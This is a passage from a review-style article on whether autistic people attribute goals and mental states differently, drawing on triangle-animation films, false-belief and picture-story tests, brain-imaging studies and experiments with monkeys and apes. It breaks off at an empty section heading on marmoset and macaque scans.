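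Critics of the double empathy account worry about this kind of flexibility. They argue that it does not specify what the mismatch consists of, and that its predictions are too vague for an experiment to disprove. Its supporters can attribute good understanding between autistic people to a shared perspective, and poor understanding to differing perspectives. Lucy Livingston and colleagues criticised the account in detail in 2024, and Emily Long and colleagues raised further concerns in 2025. The critics also point out that methodological weaknesses in many supporting studies make it hard to connect the results with a particular mental process.

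Some evidence for the double empathy account comes from real communication rather than films of triangles. When Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass information along a chain, chains of autistic people did as well as chains of non-autistic people, and mixed chains did worse. But passing on information takes more than inferring mental states, so these results do not show that autistic people are better at working out each other's thoughts. The account may be right about many everyday misunderstandings and still not explain the gaps on the standard films.

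### When viewers disagree with the labels

Researchers have to decide which answers about a film count as correct. *Seeing Social* (Varrier and Finn, 2022), the study behind The Transmitter's report on social animations, examined how far non-autistic viewers agree with these decisions. Participants watched ten 20-second films in a brain scanner and then pressed a button to say whether the shapes had interacted mentally or moved at random, or to say that they themselves were unsure. The researchers who ran the experiment had labelled five films "mental" and five "random". The analysis covered the 823 people who had responded properly to every film.

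Viewers were slightly biased towards seeing the films as social. Of the definite answers, 53 per cent were "social", although only half the films were labelled mental. Viewers were also unsure more often about films labelled random (9.4 per cent of answers) than about those labelled mental (2.7 per cent). Varrier and Finn suggest that evolution may have favoured this bias because missing a social signal can do more harm than imagining one.

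But the disagreement was limited. In one comparison, 886 people saw the coaxing film as social and 6 did not, while 876 saw the billiard-ball film as non-social and 16 saw it as social. The most divisive film showed several coloured shapes moving mechanically. It was labelled "random", but 107 of the 777 people who gave a definite answer and had usable scans called it social. Neither that film nor the other two that Varrier and Finn single out as ambiguous shows the familiar red and blue triangles. The study is therefore better evidence that people can disagree about moving shapes than that the labels for the triangle films are unreliable.

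Viewers' moods and personalities seem to matter too, since people who reported more anxiety, loneliness and similar problems were slightly more likely to see the films as social. Francesca Happé, who helped create the triangle films, told The Transmitter that researchers might need to measure anxiety and depression routinely when they test social understanding. Anxiety is common among autistic people and might lead some of them to see intentions in the aimless movement of the random films.

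Varrier and Finn did not test the distinction between goals and mental states. Their films were either "mental" or "random", and a viewer who saw only a chase had no suitable button to press. But viewers do confuse the two, as many of Andersen and colleagues' adolescents did when they sorted goal-directed films as mentalising. This confusion may make Wilson's extra gap of 0.27 too small, or the gap may be too large because the mentalising films are harder to follow.

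## Other tests of goal and belief understanding in autism

The triangle films leave it unclear whether autistic people have a special difficulty with mental states, but psychologists have also tested autistic people with dolls, picture cards and real people. In the Sally-Anne experiment by Baron-Cohen and colleagues, most of the autistic children did not take Sally's false belief into account.

*Social Cognition and Pretend Play in Autism* (Baron-Cohen, 1985), the thesis from which that experiment comes, describes a third run of the story. The marble was taken out of the basket but put back before Sally returned, and every child pointed to the basket. The autistic children could have answered correctly by attributing only a goal to Sally, or by pointing to the marble without thinking about her at all. The few autistic children who had passed the original test failed a harder test of belief,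 set at the level of a typical seven-year-old.

### Putting pictures in order

*Mechanical, behavioural and Intentional understanding of picture stories in autistic children* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1986) compared three kinds of story. Each story had four pictures. The experimenter put down the first, and the child arranged the other three.

- Mechanical: a boy kicks a rock, and it rolls down a hill.
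- Behavioural: a girl takes a boy's ice cream and eats it.
- Belief-based: a girl puts down her teddy to pick a flower. A boy takes the teddy behind her back, and she turns round and is shocked to find it gone.

A child can put the ice cream story in order by working out what the girl is trying to get. To understand the teddy story fully, the child has to realize that the girl thinks the teddy is still there.

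The autistic children ordered the mechanical and behavioural stories at least as well as typically developing preschoolers and children with Down's syndrome, and often better. They did much worse than both groups on the belief-based stories. When they told the stories afterwards, they talked about causes and behaviour but hardly ever about mental states.

The belief-based stories were not simply harder than the mechanical ones. According to Baron-Cohen's thesis, the typically developing children averaged 5.2 out of 6 on the belief-based stories, compared with 1.5 expected from guessing. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) point out in their critical review, *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, that the same children got fewer than half of the mechanical stories right. Poor attention or memory might make a group worse at everything, but it would not make the group better at mechanical stories and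 worse at belief-based ones.

Other differences between the groups could still explain the pattern. The autistic children were between 6 and 16 years old, so most had years more experience than the preschoolers with physical events such as a rock rolling. All three belief-based stories listed in the thesis end with a shocked character. A child who has trouble reading faces would miss this clue to which picture comes last, even if she understood beliefs.

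More seriously, four other research teams repeated the experiment and none found the deficit on the belief-based stories. Gernsbacher and Yergeau put the original gap at −1.71 standard deviations and the average gap in the repeats at −0.04. Their 99.9 per cent interval for the average runs from −0.69 to 0.61, and a 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.43 to 0.35. A modest deficit therefore remains possible, but not one near the original size. In one of the repeats, the autistic participants got almost everything right, so the test was too easy to reveal a small difference.

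### Copying what someone is trying to do

In an early statement of the theory, *The cognitive basis of a biological disorder*, Frith, Morton and Leslie (1991) proposed that autistic people have a specific problem understanding intentions as well as beliefs. If so, autistic children should also have trouble working out what someone is trying to do.

*Understanding of others' intentions in children with autism* (Carpenter, Pennington and Rogers, 2001) tested whether autistic children aged two and a half to five could infer an adult's goal from a failed attempt. The comparison group was children with other developmental delays. The procedure came from *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995), which found that 18-month-olds can make this inference. For example, an adult tries to pull apart a toy dumb-bell, but her hand slips. The child then gets a turn with the toy. A child who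 has understood the goal will pull the toy apart rather than copy the slip. The autistic children completed as many of the intended actions as the comparison children did.

In another condition, the adult worked on the toy out of sight, and the child saw only how it ended up. *Goals, intentions and mental states*, Hamilton's (2009) review of goal understanding in autism, notes that the children behaved much the same in both conditions. They may have attributed a goal to the hidden action too, or merely reproduced the toy's final state. After a failed attempt there is no final state to copy, but children may work out what to do from the toy itself, since there is little else to do with a dumb-bell that comes apart.

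A 2007 experiment by Hamilton and two colleagues is less open to this objection. An adult reached across her body to touch a dot on a table. Both the autistic children and typically developing children of the same verbal mental age touched the correct dot, but they didn't reach across their bodies, as they would have if they had been copying the movement. They seem to have identified the goal and chosen their own way of achieving it. In the same study, the autistic children were better than the comparison children at recognising everyday gestures.

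Csibra and Gergely had predicted that autistic children would judge actions by their efficiency, as infants do when they see a circle jump over nothing. Giacomo Vivanti and colleagues tested something close to this in 2011. According to *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, a series of blog posts replying to Gernsbacher and Yergeau, autistic children and adolescents looked more at a person's face when the person did something in an irrational way. They evidently noticed that the action made little sense in the circumstances. The participants were much older than the infants and had no intellectual disability, so the result may not hold for other autistic people.

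Hamilton concludes that autistic people understand simple goals and that they cannot all have an impairment in a single mentalising process that covers both goals and beliefs. She admits that none of the goal studies is equivalent to a false-belief test, in which the child's own view of the situation conflicts with the other person's. The closest equivalent is a test of desire, in which the child hears that a doll likes a snack the child dislikes and has to predict which snack the doll will choose. In a 2005 study, autistic children did well on this test but poorly on false-belief tests. Autistic children also talk about desires as often as children with other learning difficulties do, but they talk about beliefs less often.

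A desire is a mental state, so these results place the division within mentalising, between desires and beliefs, rather than between goals and mental states. However, typically developing children also pass the desire test well before the false-belief test, so autistic children may do better on the desire test because it is easier.

Researchers can ask adults to explain an action as well as to predict it. An explanation may cite a desire ("she wanted the biscuits") or a belief ("she thought they were in the cupboard"), and puzzling actions usually need an explanation that cites a belief. Korman (2017), in *Puzzles of Human Behavior*, studies how autistic and non-autistic people make sense of such actions. In related work, she asks whether autistic adults have trouble inferring a mental state or trouble integrating it with other information. The same question arises for the autistic viewers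 who mentioned mental states that did not fit the triangle films. They may have had all the concepts they needed and still failed to connect one triangle's persuasion with the other's reluctance.

### Trouble with actions and with animacy

Not every study finds that autistic people understand actions normally. The autistic children in Bowler and Thommen's study rarely described a chase as one shape acting on another. Hamilton also reports a 2006 study by Tiziana Zalla and colleagues in which autistic participants had trouble ordering pictures of someone acting on an object, but no trouble with pictures of people interacting. That finding is hard to reconcile with the 1986 results, and Hamilton does not resolve the conflict.

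Difficulty recognising that something is alive may be one source of trouble. Congiu, Schlottmann and Ray (2010), in *Unimpaired Perception of Social and Physical Causality, but Impaired Perception of Animacy*, had autistic children with an average age of 13 and an average verbal mental age of 9.6 match 14 short animations to pictures. The children recognised that one shape was moving in reaction to another about as well as other children of the same verbal age. But they had difficulty recognising that squares that changed shape as they moved were moving like animals. When the experimenters prompted them to think of the shapes as alive, they saw more social causes in the animations.

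A child could therefore do badly on a film of a chase because she misses a cue that the shapes are agents, even if she understands what chasing is. She would have trouble noticing when to attribute a goal. This might also help explain why autistic people do somewhat worse on the goal-directed triangle films but well at copying people, who are obviously agents.

### Do the tests measure a theory of mind?

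Gernsbacher and Yergeau reject the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. They argue that failing false-belief tests is not specific to autism, because many other children often fail them, including deaf children, blind children, and children with language impairments or epilepsy. They also argue that the claim does not hold for all autistic people, since many pass. They add that the best-known findings came from groups of about 20 autistic people or fewer and have often failed to replicate.

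The failures to replicate are less complete than this suggests. In the Strange Stories test, a listener has to explain why a character said something that was not literally true, such as a white lie or a joke. Autistic people scored about 1.70 standard deviations below non-autistic people in the early studies, but the average gap in over a dozen repeats was 0.23. Gernsbacher and Yergeau treat this as a failure to replicate because their 99.9 per cent confidence interval just includes zero (−0.48 to 0.02). A 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.38 to −0.08, which most researchers would take as evidence of a small deficit. The pooled triangle results, published two years later, also show a gap, though a much smaller one than the first studies found.

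Their evidence that scores on the different tests correlate weakly is stronger. In the Eyes test, people see a photograph of someone's eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person feels. Across 27 samples, scores on this test and on the Strange Stories had an average correlation of only 0.09. Several large samples also showed no significant correlation between the Strange Stories and the triangle films. If all three tests reliably measured one capacity, people who did well on one should tend to do well on the others. Either the tests are unreliable or they measure different things, and in both cases a low score on one is poor evidence of a general inability to understand minds.

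Scores on the tests also seem to predict little about social life. Gernsbacher and Yergeau list dozens of samples in which scores did not significantly predict autistic traits, empathy or everyday social skills. Baron-Cohen and his colleagues used machine learning to look for characteristics that distinguished high from low scorers on a theory-of-mind test in a sample of 395 autistic adults. Only skill with language did, while sex, age, anxiety, empathy and the severity of autistic symptoms did not.

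Language ability may explain many of the failures. In studies that Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite, comprehension of spoken language accounts for nearly half of the variation in false-belief scores, and vocabulary for nearly three-quarters. Vocabulary can predict the scores better than whether a child is autistic does. Some researchers reply that autistic people who pass the tests use language to work out answers that others see intuitively. Gernsbacher and Yergeau find it odd that people with communication difficulties would be the ones to rely on language.

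But false-belief scores may correlate with language because children need conversation to learn about beliefs. A child with little language may then fail the test because she does not yet understand false beliefs, so the correlation does not show that the test measures only language. The review also reports that children with fewer siblings or fewer adult relatives nearby are more likely to fail, which would fit this explanation.

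In their last argument against a theory-of-mind deficit, Gernsbacher and Yergeau list 19 studies in which autistic people understood other people's intentions, goals or desires, including the one by Carpenter and colleagues. These studies are evidence against the 1991 proposal, which included intentions in the deficit, but not against a theory like Leslie's, on which autism impairs the understanding of attitudes such as belief and spares that of goals. Hamilton used some of the same studies to argue that mentalising has several parts.

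According to the blog series, autistic people can usually tell what someone is trying to do with an object, at least when the person uses it in the ordinary way, but this ability does not extend to social goals such as making a good impression. In a 2007 study that Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite in support of their view, autistic people watched dots that showed a person's movements. They were as good as other people at identifying actions and states such as being tired or itchy, but worse at naming emotions. Some described a frightened person as someone who walks forwards and then goes back.

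The series also considers other ways autistic people could have passed the tests. In *Intention Perception in High Functioning People with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, for instance, participants might have picked "flirting" only because the other labels fitted the movements less well. That is possible, but critics could explain away almost any success this way. Gernsbacher and Yergeau complain that whenever autistic people pass a test, researchers treat it as too insensitive and devise a harder one. Harder tests usually also demand more language and memory, which makes failure still more difficult to interpret.

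### Comparisons matched for difficulty and language

Three of the goal studies compared autistic people with others of similar verbal ability: Hamilton's experiment with the dots, Congiu and colleagues' animations, and the displays of chasing and flirting. None found a deficit in identifying goals or social causes. Since none included an equally difficult test of belief, they support only the first part of the claim that autistic people understand goals but not beliefs.

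The false-photograph test, which older autistic children pass although they fail false-belief tests, is a better control for the belief half. In the version described in The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, Sally photographs the ball before Anne moves it, so the test should demand much the same language and memory skills as the false-belief test. Baron-Cohen has used the contrast between the two tests to respond to the objection that other children also fail false-belief tests, suggesting that children with other disabilities may find both equally hard. But the photograph test can't distinguish understanding beliefs from understanding goals, only from understanding pictures, because nobody's goal matters in it.

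White, Hill and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Strange Stories*, compared stories that required children to understand mental states with equally difficult stories about people, animals or nature that did not. Autistic children who had done badly on separate theory-of-mind tests were furthest behind the comparison children on the mental-state stories, followed by the stories about people and then those about animals. They did about as well as the comparison children on the nature stories. They therefore had the most difficulty with mental states, but also had some difficulty with stories about people and animals that did not require mentalising. White and colleagues had chosen these children for their poor mentalising, so the results are weak evidence about autistic children who pass theory-of-mind tests.

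## Brain imaging of goal and mental-state attribution

People can score badly on behavioural tests for reasons unrelated to goals or minds. Brain scans offer another kind of evidence. If people used one part of the brain to attribute goals and another to attribute mental states, that would be some evidence for two separate capacities. Most researchers have used positron emission tomography (PET), which traces blood flow with a mildly radioactive substance, or functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in the blood's oxygen. Both measure nerve cell activity in a region indirectly.

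The whole brain is active all the time, so researchers have to compare activity between two conditions. Suppose the activity in some region averages 100 units during random triangle films, 104 during goal-directed films and 110 during mentalising films. Subtracting the random average from the mentalising average leaves 10 units, which reflect everything that differs between the two kinds of film, including goals, mental states and the triangles' paths. Subtracting the goal-directed average instead leaves 6 units and removes more of the unwanted differences.

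Even those 6 units could come from a single capacity. The mentalising films are harder to follow, and a region that helps people interpret any behaviour might be more active during them. A second region with the opposite pattern, more active for goals than for mental states, would be better evidence for two capacities. It wouldn't be conclusive, though, because some regions become less active whenever a task gets harder. Activity in the same place doesn't prove that there is only one capacity either, because the smallest area a scanner can measure contains a great many nerve cells, and neighbouring cells may have different functions.

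### The first scans of the triangle films

Castelli (2000), in *Movement and Mind*, used PET to scan six healthy adults while they watched silent films of moving shapes. Some films led viewers to attribute mental states and others led them to describe simple actions. Four areas were more active when viewers attributed mental states:

- the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes
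- the temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the side of the brain, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet
- the underside and tip of the temporal lobes
- part of the visual cortex, at the back of the brain.

Earlier studies had linked these areas to attributing mental states in stories and pictures, to perceiving how bodies move, and to monitoring oneself. Castelli suggested that they form a network for processing information about intentions. The extra activity in the visual cortex is a reason for caution, because the triangles also move differently in the mentalising films.

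Six people is a very small sample, but the basic result has held up. Moessnang, Baumeister and colleagues scanned 394 people with fMRI for *Social brain activation during mentalizing in a large autism cohort* (2020) and found strong responses in much the same areas.

Castelli also speculated that the ability to infer mental states evolved from the ability to make inferences about other creatures' actions. Scans of adults cannot test this claim about evolution, but it resembles Csibra and Gergely's view that mentalising grows out of goal attribution.

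### A region that responds to changes of goal

The superior temporal sulcus is a long groove in the side of the brain. Its rear part, the posterior superior temporal sulcus, lies next to the temporoparietal junction and responds to the way people and animals move. Viewers can recognise a walking person from a few moving dots, but not if the dots' positions or timing are rearranged. In *A region of right posterior superior temporal sulcus responds to observed intentional actions*, Saxe, Xiao and colleagues (2004) describe several imaging studies that link this kind of perception to the region. They concluded that part of it responds to intentional action, which would tie it to goals as well as to bodily movement.

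Shapes provide a cleaner test because they have no bodies. Gao and colleagues (2012), in *Dissociating the Detection of Intentionality from Animacy in the Right Posterior Superior Temporal Sulcus*, found more activity in that region when moving shapes seemed to change their goals than in three control conditions. In the first, the shapes kept the same goal, so looking alive was not enough to explain the extra activity. In the second, the shapes moved in a similar way, but viewers did not see the movement as goal-directed. In the third, shapes abruptly appeared or disappeared, so the region was probably not responding to sudden events in general.

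A viewer can notice that a shape has changed its goal without considering what it believes or feels, so the result is evidence about goal attribution, even though the paper's title refers to "intentionality". The region involved is close to or overlaps one that Castelli had linked to mental states. Shultz, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *The posterior superior temporal sulcus is sensitive to the outcome of human*, also found that the region's activity depends on how an action turns out, whether or not a person performs it. They acknowledge a dispute about whether earlier studies had shown any response to goals.

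In the triangle studies, the difference in response between mentalising and random films may reflect interaction rather than mental states, because the triangles interact in the goal-directed and mentalising films but ignore each other in the random ones. *Perceiving Social Interactions* (2017) reports that one part of this region responds strongly when people watch two agents interact, and that neither the agents' individual goals nor their looking alive easily explains the response.

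### Where goals and beliefs seem to be processed

Marsh and Hamilton (2011), in *Dissociation of mirroring and mentalising systems in autism*, describe a common division between two sets of brain regions. The mirror system consists of parts of the lower frontal and parietal lobes that researchers think link the actions we see with those we perform. The mentalising network consists mainly of the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, and is active when people think about beliefs and desires.

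Some of the evidence that the mirror system deals with goals comes from experiments that use repetition. A brain region usually responds less when it processes the same information twice in a row. If its activity drops when a goal repeats, even though the movement changes, the region probably distinguishes between goals. In *Spatio-Temporal Dynamics of Human Intention Understanding in Temporo-Parietal Cortex*, Ortigue, Thompson and colleagues (2009) repeated what they call the intention behind a hand's contact with an object. Activity fell in the lower frontal lobe, the anterior intraparietal sulcus (the front part of a groove in the parietal lobe) and the right superior temporal sulcus.

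| Region | Evidence about goals | Evidence about mental states |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior intraparietal sulcus | Activity falls when a goal repeats | Little |
| Posterior superior temporal sulcus | Activity rises when a shape's goal seems to change | More active in mentalising films |
| Temporoparietal junction | Mixed results with inefficient actions | Active when people think about beliefs |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | Mixed results with inefficient actions | Active when people think about beliefs and desires |

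The overlap is greatest in the posterior superior temporal sulcus, but its extent depends partly on how researchers name brain regions. Castelli treats the superior temporal sulcus and the temporoparietal junction as one area, while other researchers distinguish them. Researchers also blur their images before analysing them, to reduce noise and make different people's brains easier to compare. In their 2002 study of autism, Castelli and colleagues blurred the images over 16 millimetres, which could easily merge a region that responds to goals with a neighbouring one that responds to beliefs.

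Even if people use partly separate brain regions to attribute goals and mental states, that would not settle how the two capacities are related. Marsh and Hamilton note that some researchers think the mirror system has to develop before people can mentalise, while others think the two systems are independent. On either view, someone could have an intact goal system and still have trouble attributing beliefs.

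### Small studies of autism

In the 2002 study, Castelli and colleagues used PET to scan ten autistic and ten non-autistic adults. The autistic adults' descriptions of the films pointed to a selective difficulty with mental states. During the mentalising films, they had less activity than the non-autistic adults in the posterior superior temporal sulcus, the adjoining temporoparietal junction and the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex. Castelli and colleagues suggested that mentalising difficulties might begin with a failure to extract social meaning from what a person sees.

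Ten people per group is a very small sample, and later studies of the triangle films were hardly larger. Kana (2015) compared 13 autistic children and adolescents with 13 others. In studies of social understanding more generally, researchers have found reduced activity, increased activity and no difference in autistic people, often in different brain regions.

Marsh and Hamilton used fMRI to look at both sets of regions in 18 autistic and 19 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ. In their 2.5-second films, a hand took one of two objects, such as an apple or a ball. The hand reached straight for the object, reached over a red barrier, made the same detour with no visible barrier, or, in digitally edited films, passed through the barrier. The first two actions are efficient and the other two are not. A detour, like a circle's jump, makes sense only if there is something to get over. Other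 films showed a shape drifting across the screen.

In both groups, the left anterior intraparietal sulcus was more active for hands than for shapes. Its activity also fell when the hand took the same object twice in a row, although the objects' positions varied. This drop passed the corrected statistical threshold only in the autistic adults, but it did not reliably differ between the groups. On this measure, there was no evidence that the autistic adults' brains processed the goals of these actions abnormally.

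In the medial prefrontal cortex, by contrast, the non-autistic adults showed less activity for inefficient actions than for efficient ones, while the autistic adults showed no difference. A direct test confirmed that the groups differed. Marsh and Hamilton concluded that autism affects the mirror and mentalising systems differently.

However, an earlier study by Marcel Brass and colleagues found that inefficient actions increase activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and engage the temporoparietal junction. In Marsh and Hamilton's study, the temporoparietal junction did not respond to inefficiency, and prefrontal activity in the non-autistic adults decreased. Marsh and Hamilton therefore accept that they cannot say the non-autistic adults mentalised more. A third study found no effect of inefficiency in either region. The three experiments used very different films, which may explain the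 disagreement.

It is also doubtful that this experiment tested mentalising at all, because noticing that a hand has made a pointless detour takes only the teleological stance. Researchers who infer mentalising from prefrontal activity assume that this region does nothing else. The part most relevant to mental states took place outside the scanner, when participants judged the states of the triangles in four mentalising films. The autistic adults averaged 2.1 correct answers out of 8, about what guessing would produce, and the others averaged 3.7.

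The autistic adults also had some trouble with actions. For example, they made more errors when choosing which hand posture fitted a cartoon of someone sewing or waving. In the scanner, two areas outside the usual mirror system responded more to hands than to shapes only in the non-autistic adults. One area was near the middle of the brain and the other was on the underside of the temporal lobes, but the group difference in the temporal area was no longer reliable after the researchers adjusted for non-verbal IQ. The study is reasonable evidence that one goal-related region works normally in some autistic adults, but it only weakly supports the claim that their difficulty is confined to mental states.

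### The large European study

Moessnang and colleagues tested the 2002 result on a much larger scale, as part of the Longitudinal European Autism Project. They scanned 205 autistic and 189 non-autistic people, aged about 7 to 31, at six European centres. During the scan, participants watched four random, four goal-directed and four mentalising films, and after each one pressed a button to say which kind it was.

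In the main analysis, average brain activity did not differ reliably between the two groups, either across the whole brain or in the areas where the researchers had expected a difference. The study was large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations in any one region. The scores also varied in much the same way in both groups, so the average is unlikely to have masked a large subgroup with very low activity.

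The main analysis provides little evidence about goals because of how the researchers coded the films. They numbered the random, goal-directed and mentalising films 1, 2 and 3 and looked for regions where activity rose with the number. With equal numbers of films of similar length, the slope of the best-fitting line is half the difference in activity between the mentalising and random films, so activity during the goal-directed films doesn't affect it. In the invented region with activity of 100, 104 and 110, the slope is 5. It would still be 5 if activity during the goal-directed films were 100, as in a region that responds only to mental states, or 110, as in a region that responds equally to goals and mental states.

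Moessnang and colleagues also compared the mentalising films directly with the goal-directed ones, which is the more useful contrast here. Among participants under 18, activity in a small area of the upper medial prefrontal cortex differed more between the two kinds of film in autistic people than in non-autistic people, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They found no such group difference among adults. In another analysis, autistic people whose parents reported more autistic traits had more activity in the same part of the brain, though this result was not significant without one centre's data. The researchers suggest that some autistic people may work harder to reach the same answer, which is possible, but the researchers ran many comparisons, and a few small differences could easily be due to chance.

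This study did not find what the 2002 study had found. The simplest explanation is that small studies often exaggerate differences or find ones that are not there. The participants in the later study may also have had milder difficulties, since it excluded people with an IQ of 75 or below and 74 people who had moved their heads too much. But restricting the analysis to the more severely affected participants did not change the result.

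Using buttons may also have affected the results. Participants knew they would have to classify each film, whereas in the 2002 study they described the films in their own words. Some psychologists think autistic people can mentalise when asked to but do so less spontaneously. However, Moessnang and colleagues point out that earlier studies using buttons had found differences in performance. Their participants had also described the films freely on another day, and the groups did not differ then either.

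Autistic participants correctly classified 83 per cent of the mentalising films and the other participants 86 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. If the autistic participants understood the films about as well as the others, we would not necessarily expect their brain activity to differ. The results are strong evidence against reduced activity as a general sign of autism, but they do not show what happens in the brain of someone who mistakes coaxing for pushing.

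A typical brain response also does not guarantee that a person can reason about beliefs. Moessnang and colleagues cite a study that found a distinct and active mentalising network in three-year-olds, whether or not they did well on explicit tests of mentalising.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Brain Activity During Theory of Mind Tasks in Autistic Individuals*, combined 18 fMRI studies of 328 autistic and 314 non-autistic people. They concluded that the temporoparietal junction and several deeper regions on the right side, including the thalamus, are less involved in mentalising in autistic people.

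Li and colleagues identified these networks indirectly. They took the locations where each study had reported the most activity, and used scans of 1,000 healthy volunteers at rest to find regions whose activity usually rises and falls together with activity at those locations. They counted a region as part of a group's network if it was linked to the locations in more than 60 per cent of the studies. The connections in the "autistic" network were therefore measured in healthy volunteers, not in autistic people.

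Few of the pooled tasks tested how people attribute goals. Participants looked at injured hands and feet, judged emotions from faces, or pressed a button when a character's eyes moved, a task that barely requires mentalising. Two studies tested false beliefs and only two used moving triangles. A few others asked about intentions. In one of these, people judged photographs of someone handling household objects, and the autistic group made more errors about both the person's intention and how the person was using the object. Because Li and colleagues combined all these tasks, their results cannot show whether autistic people's brains process goals normally.

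Li and colleagues interpret the results as a difference in how autistic people process information, rather than a deficit in the core ability to understand minds. The behavioural results give this some support, since autistic people made more errors in only 6 of the 16 studies they counted. But one of the regions they found less involved in autism is the temporoparietal junction, which they assign to the stage at which people work out beliefs and intentions. The 18 studies do not include the European project, which scanned more than half as many people as all 18 combined and found no average difference.

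## Monkeys and apes watching moving shapes

Films of moving shapes contain no words, so researchers can also show them to other primates. If goal attribution evolved before mentalising, a monkey or an ape might recognise that one triangle is chasing another but not that one is tricking another. Monkeys and apes cannot describe what they saw, so these experiments measure where they look, what they choose and how they react.

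### A jumping block and a hill

In 2004 the psychologist Claudia Uller gave four infant chimpanzees, aged between five and eleven months, a version of the barrier test that one-year-old children pass. A block jumped over a wall and touched a ball. Then the wall was removed, and the block either jumped as before or went straight to the ball. The chimpanzees looked at the needless jump for 6.0 seconds on average and at the straight path for 2.4. In a control session some weeks earlier or later, the wall had stood behind the block, out of its way, and the chimpanzees then looked longer at the straight path, for 5.7 seconds against 2.7 for the jump.

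The control result makes the main one more convincing because it suggests that a new path attracted these infants, yet they looked longer at the old one after watching the block clear a wall. All four showed the same pattern in both sessions, which would happen about once in 256 times if each longer look were a coin toss. Still, four animals are very few, and Uller had retracted an earlier version with adult chimpanzees because trial lengths had accidentally varied. In *Goal attribution to inanimate moving objects by Japanese macaques (Macaca fuscata)*, Atsumi, Koda and Masataka (2017) cite the chimpanzee work as evidence that apes attribute goals to moving shapes. In *No evidence that monkeys attribute mental states to animated shapes*, Schafroth, Basile and colleagues (2021) think the chimpanzees may only have shown that they know how objects relate to one another.

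Krupenye and Hare (2018), in *Bonobos Prefer Individuals that Hinder Others over Those that Help*, tested 24 bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. The bonobos watched two cartoons on a tablet in which a circle tried three times to climb a steep hill and failed. In one cartoon, a second shape then pushed the circle to the top from below, and in the other, a different shape pushed it back down from above. Each bonobo chose four times between paper cut-outs of the helper and the hinderer, both lying on pieces of apple. The bonobos chose the hinderer 62.5 per cent of the time. Eleven chose it on most of their trials, two chose the helper on most, and the other eleven chose each equally often.

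Only the adults had a reliable preference. They also tended to approach a person who had snatched a toy rather than one who had tried to return it. Krupenye and Hare suspect that bonobos are drawn to dominant individuals, who make useful allies. In another film, one shape repeatedly drove another away from a spot in the middle of the screen, and bonobos chose the dominant shape on 60 per cent of trials.

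Both the helper and the hinderer push the circle, so a bonobo that tells them apart seems to have noticed where the circle was trying to go. That would require attributing a goal to the circle, but not a belief. A simpler explanation is that the bonobo noticed which shape won when two of them pushed against each other.

Unlike Heider and Simmel's triangles, these shapes had eyes, with white surrounds and dark pupils. Krupenye and Hare added them because apes are sensitive to eyes. In the control films, a shape pushed an eyeless circle that never moved by itself, and the bonobos had no reliable preference (on average, they chose the shape that pushed it down on 44 per cent of trials), so the direction of the pushing does not explain the main result. But the control circle lacked both the eyes and the attempts to climb, so we cannot tell which of these mattered, or whether movement alone would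 have been enough.

Hirel, Meunier and colleagues (2025), in *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer*, showed the same films to 12 monkeys of a tolerant, sociable species. Over four choices each, the monkeys chose the helper 26 times and the hinderer 22 times (46 per cent). With so few animals and choices, the gap between this and the bonobos' 62.5 per cent for the hinderer is only borderline evidence that the species differ. The macaques watched the films only about 40 per cent of the time, and Hirel and colleagues doubt that they saw shapes with stuck-on eyes as social beings. The procedure also differed slightly. The bonobos could handle the cut-out they had chosen, but the macaques could not, because they would have eaten it.

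### Monkeys and the Frith-Happé films

Schafroth and colleagues showed six rhesus macaques the twelve Frith-Happé animations, cut to 18 seconds each, and tracked their eyes. In an earlier study, people's fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) were longest during the mentalising animations, shorter during the goal-directed ones and shortest during the random ones. Fixations were also longer for animations that people described in more mental terms. If macaques see what we see in the triangles, their fixations should follow the same order.

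The macaques' longest fixations came during the goal-directed films, and their fixations during the mentalising films were no longer than during the random ones. They also spent more of their time watching the goal-directed films, 40 per cent against 25 per cent for each of the other kinds. An animal that sees goals but not mental states might show this pattern, but motion could also explain at least part of it, because the goal-directed films contain the most vigorous movement. When Schafroth and colleagues allowed for motion, the difference in fixation length, which only one of the six monkeys had shown individually, disappeared. The difference in total watching time disappeared with one measure of motion and shrank with another.

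The motion analysis shows that we can explain where the monkeys looked without supposing that they saw a chase. It does not rule out that they saw goals. Chases are fast by nature, so the films that show a goal also have the most movement, and with only four films of each kind it is hard to separate goals from movement.

The macaques showed little interest in any of the films, watching for 30 per cent of the time on average and otherwise looking around a familiar room. Macaques in the same laboratory typically watch films of other monkeys, food or predators for 60 to 80 per cent of the time. Schafroth and colleagues calculated that three animals would have been enough to detect an effect as large as the human one. The study therefore rules out a macaque response that strong, but it could have missed a weaker one, especially since the animals watched so little.

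In *Gaze patterns and brain activations in humans and marmosets*, Dureux, Zanini and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with 11 people and 11 marmosets, small South American monkeys that live in close family groups and share the care of their young.

| Average length of a fixation | Mentalising films | Goal-directed films | Random films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 433 ms | 280 ms | 308 ms |
| Marmosets | 234 ms | 220 ms | 236 ms |

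The length of the marmosets' fixations hardly varied with the type of film. The humans' fixations were longer during the mentalising films, but they were not longer during goal-directed films than during random ones, so even the humans did not fully reproduce the three-step order found earlier.

Dureux and colleagues also measured the proportion of time each viewer spent looking at or near each triangle. People watched the big red triangle most in the mentalising films, less in the goal-directed films and least in the random ones. Marmosets also watched it more in the mentalising films, by 13 percentage points, but did not distinguish between the goal-directed and random films. Neither species varied reliably in how much it watched the blue triangle.

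A visual explanation of this result seems more likely than a social one. Roux and colleagues found that the triangles move less in the mentalising films, and a large triangle that moves less is easier to keep looking at. Dureux and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that marmosets respond in some special way to complex social interactions. But at face value, the result would mean that marmosets notice coaxing and mocking but miss a chase. None of the theories of goal attribution and mentalising predicts that, because understanding that the red triangle is coaxing includes understanding what it is trying to bring about.

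### Scans of marmosets and macaques

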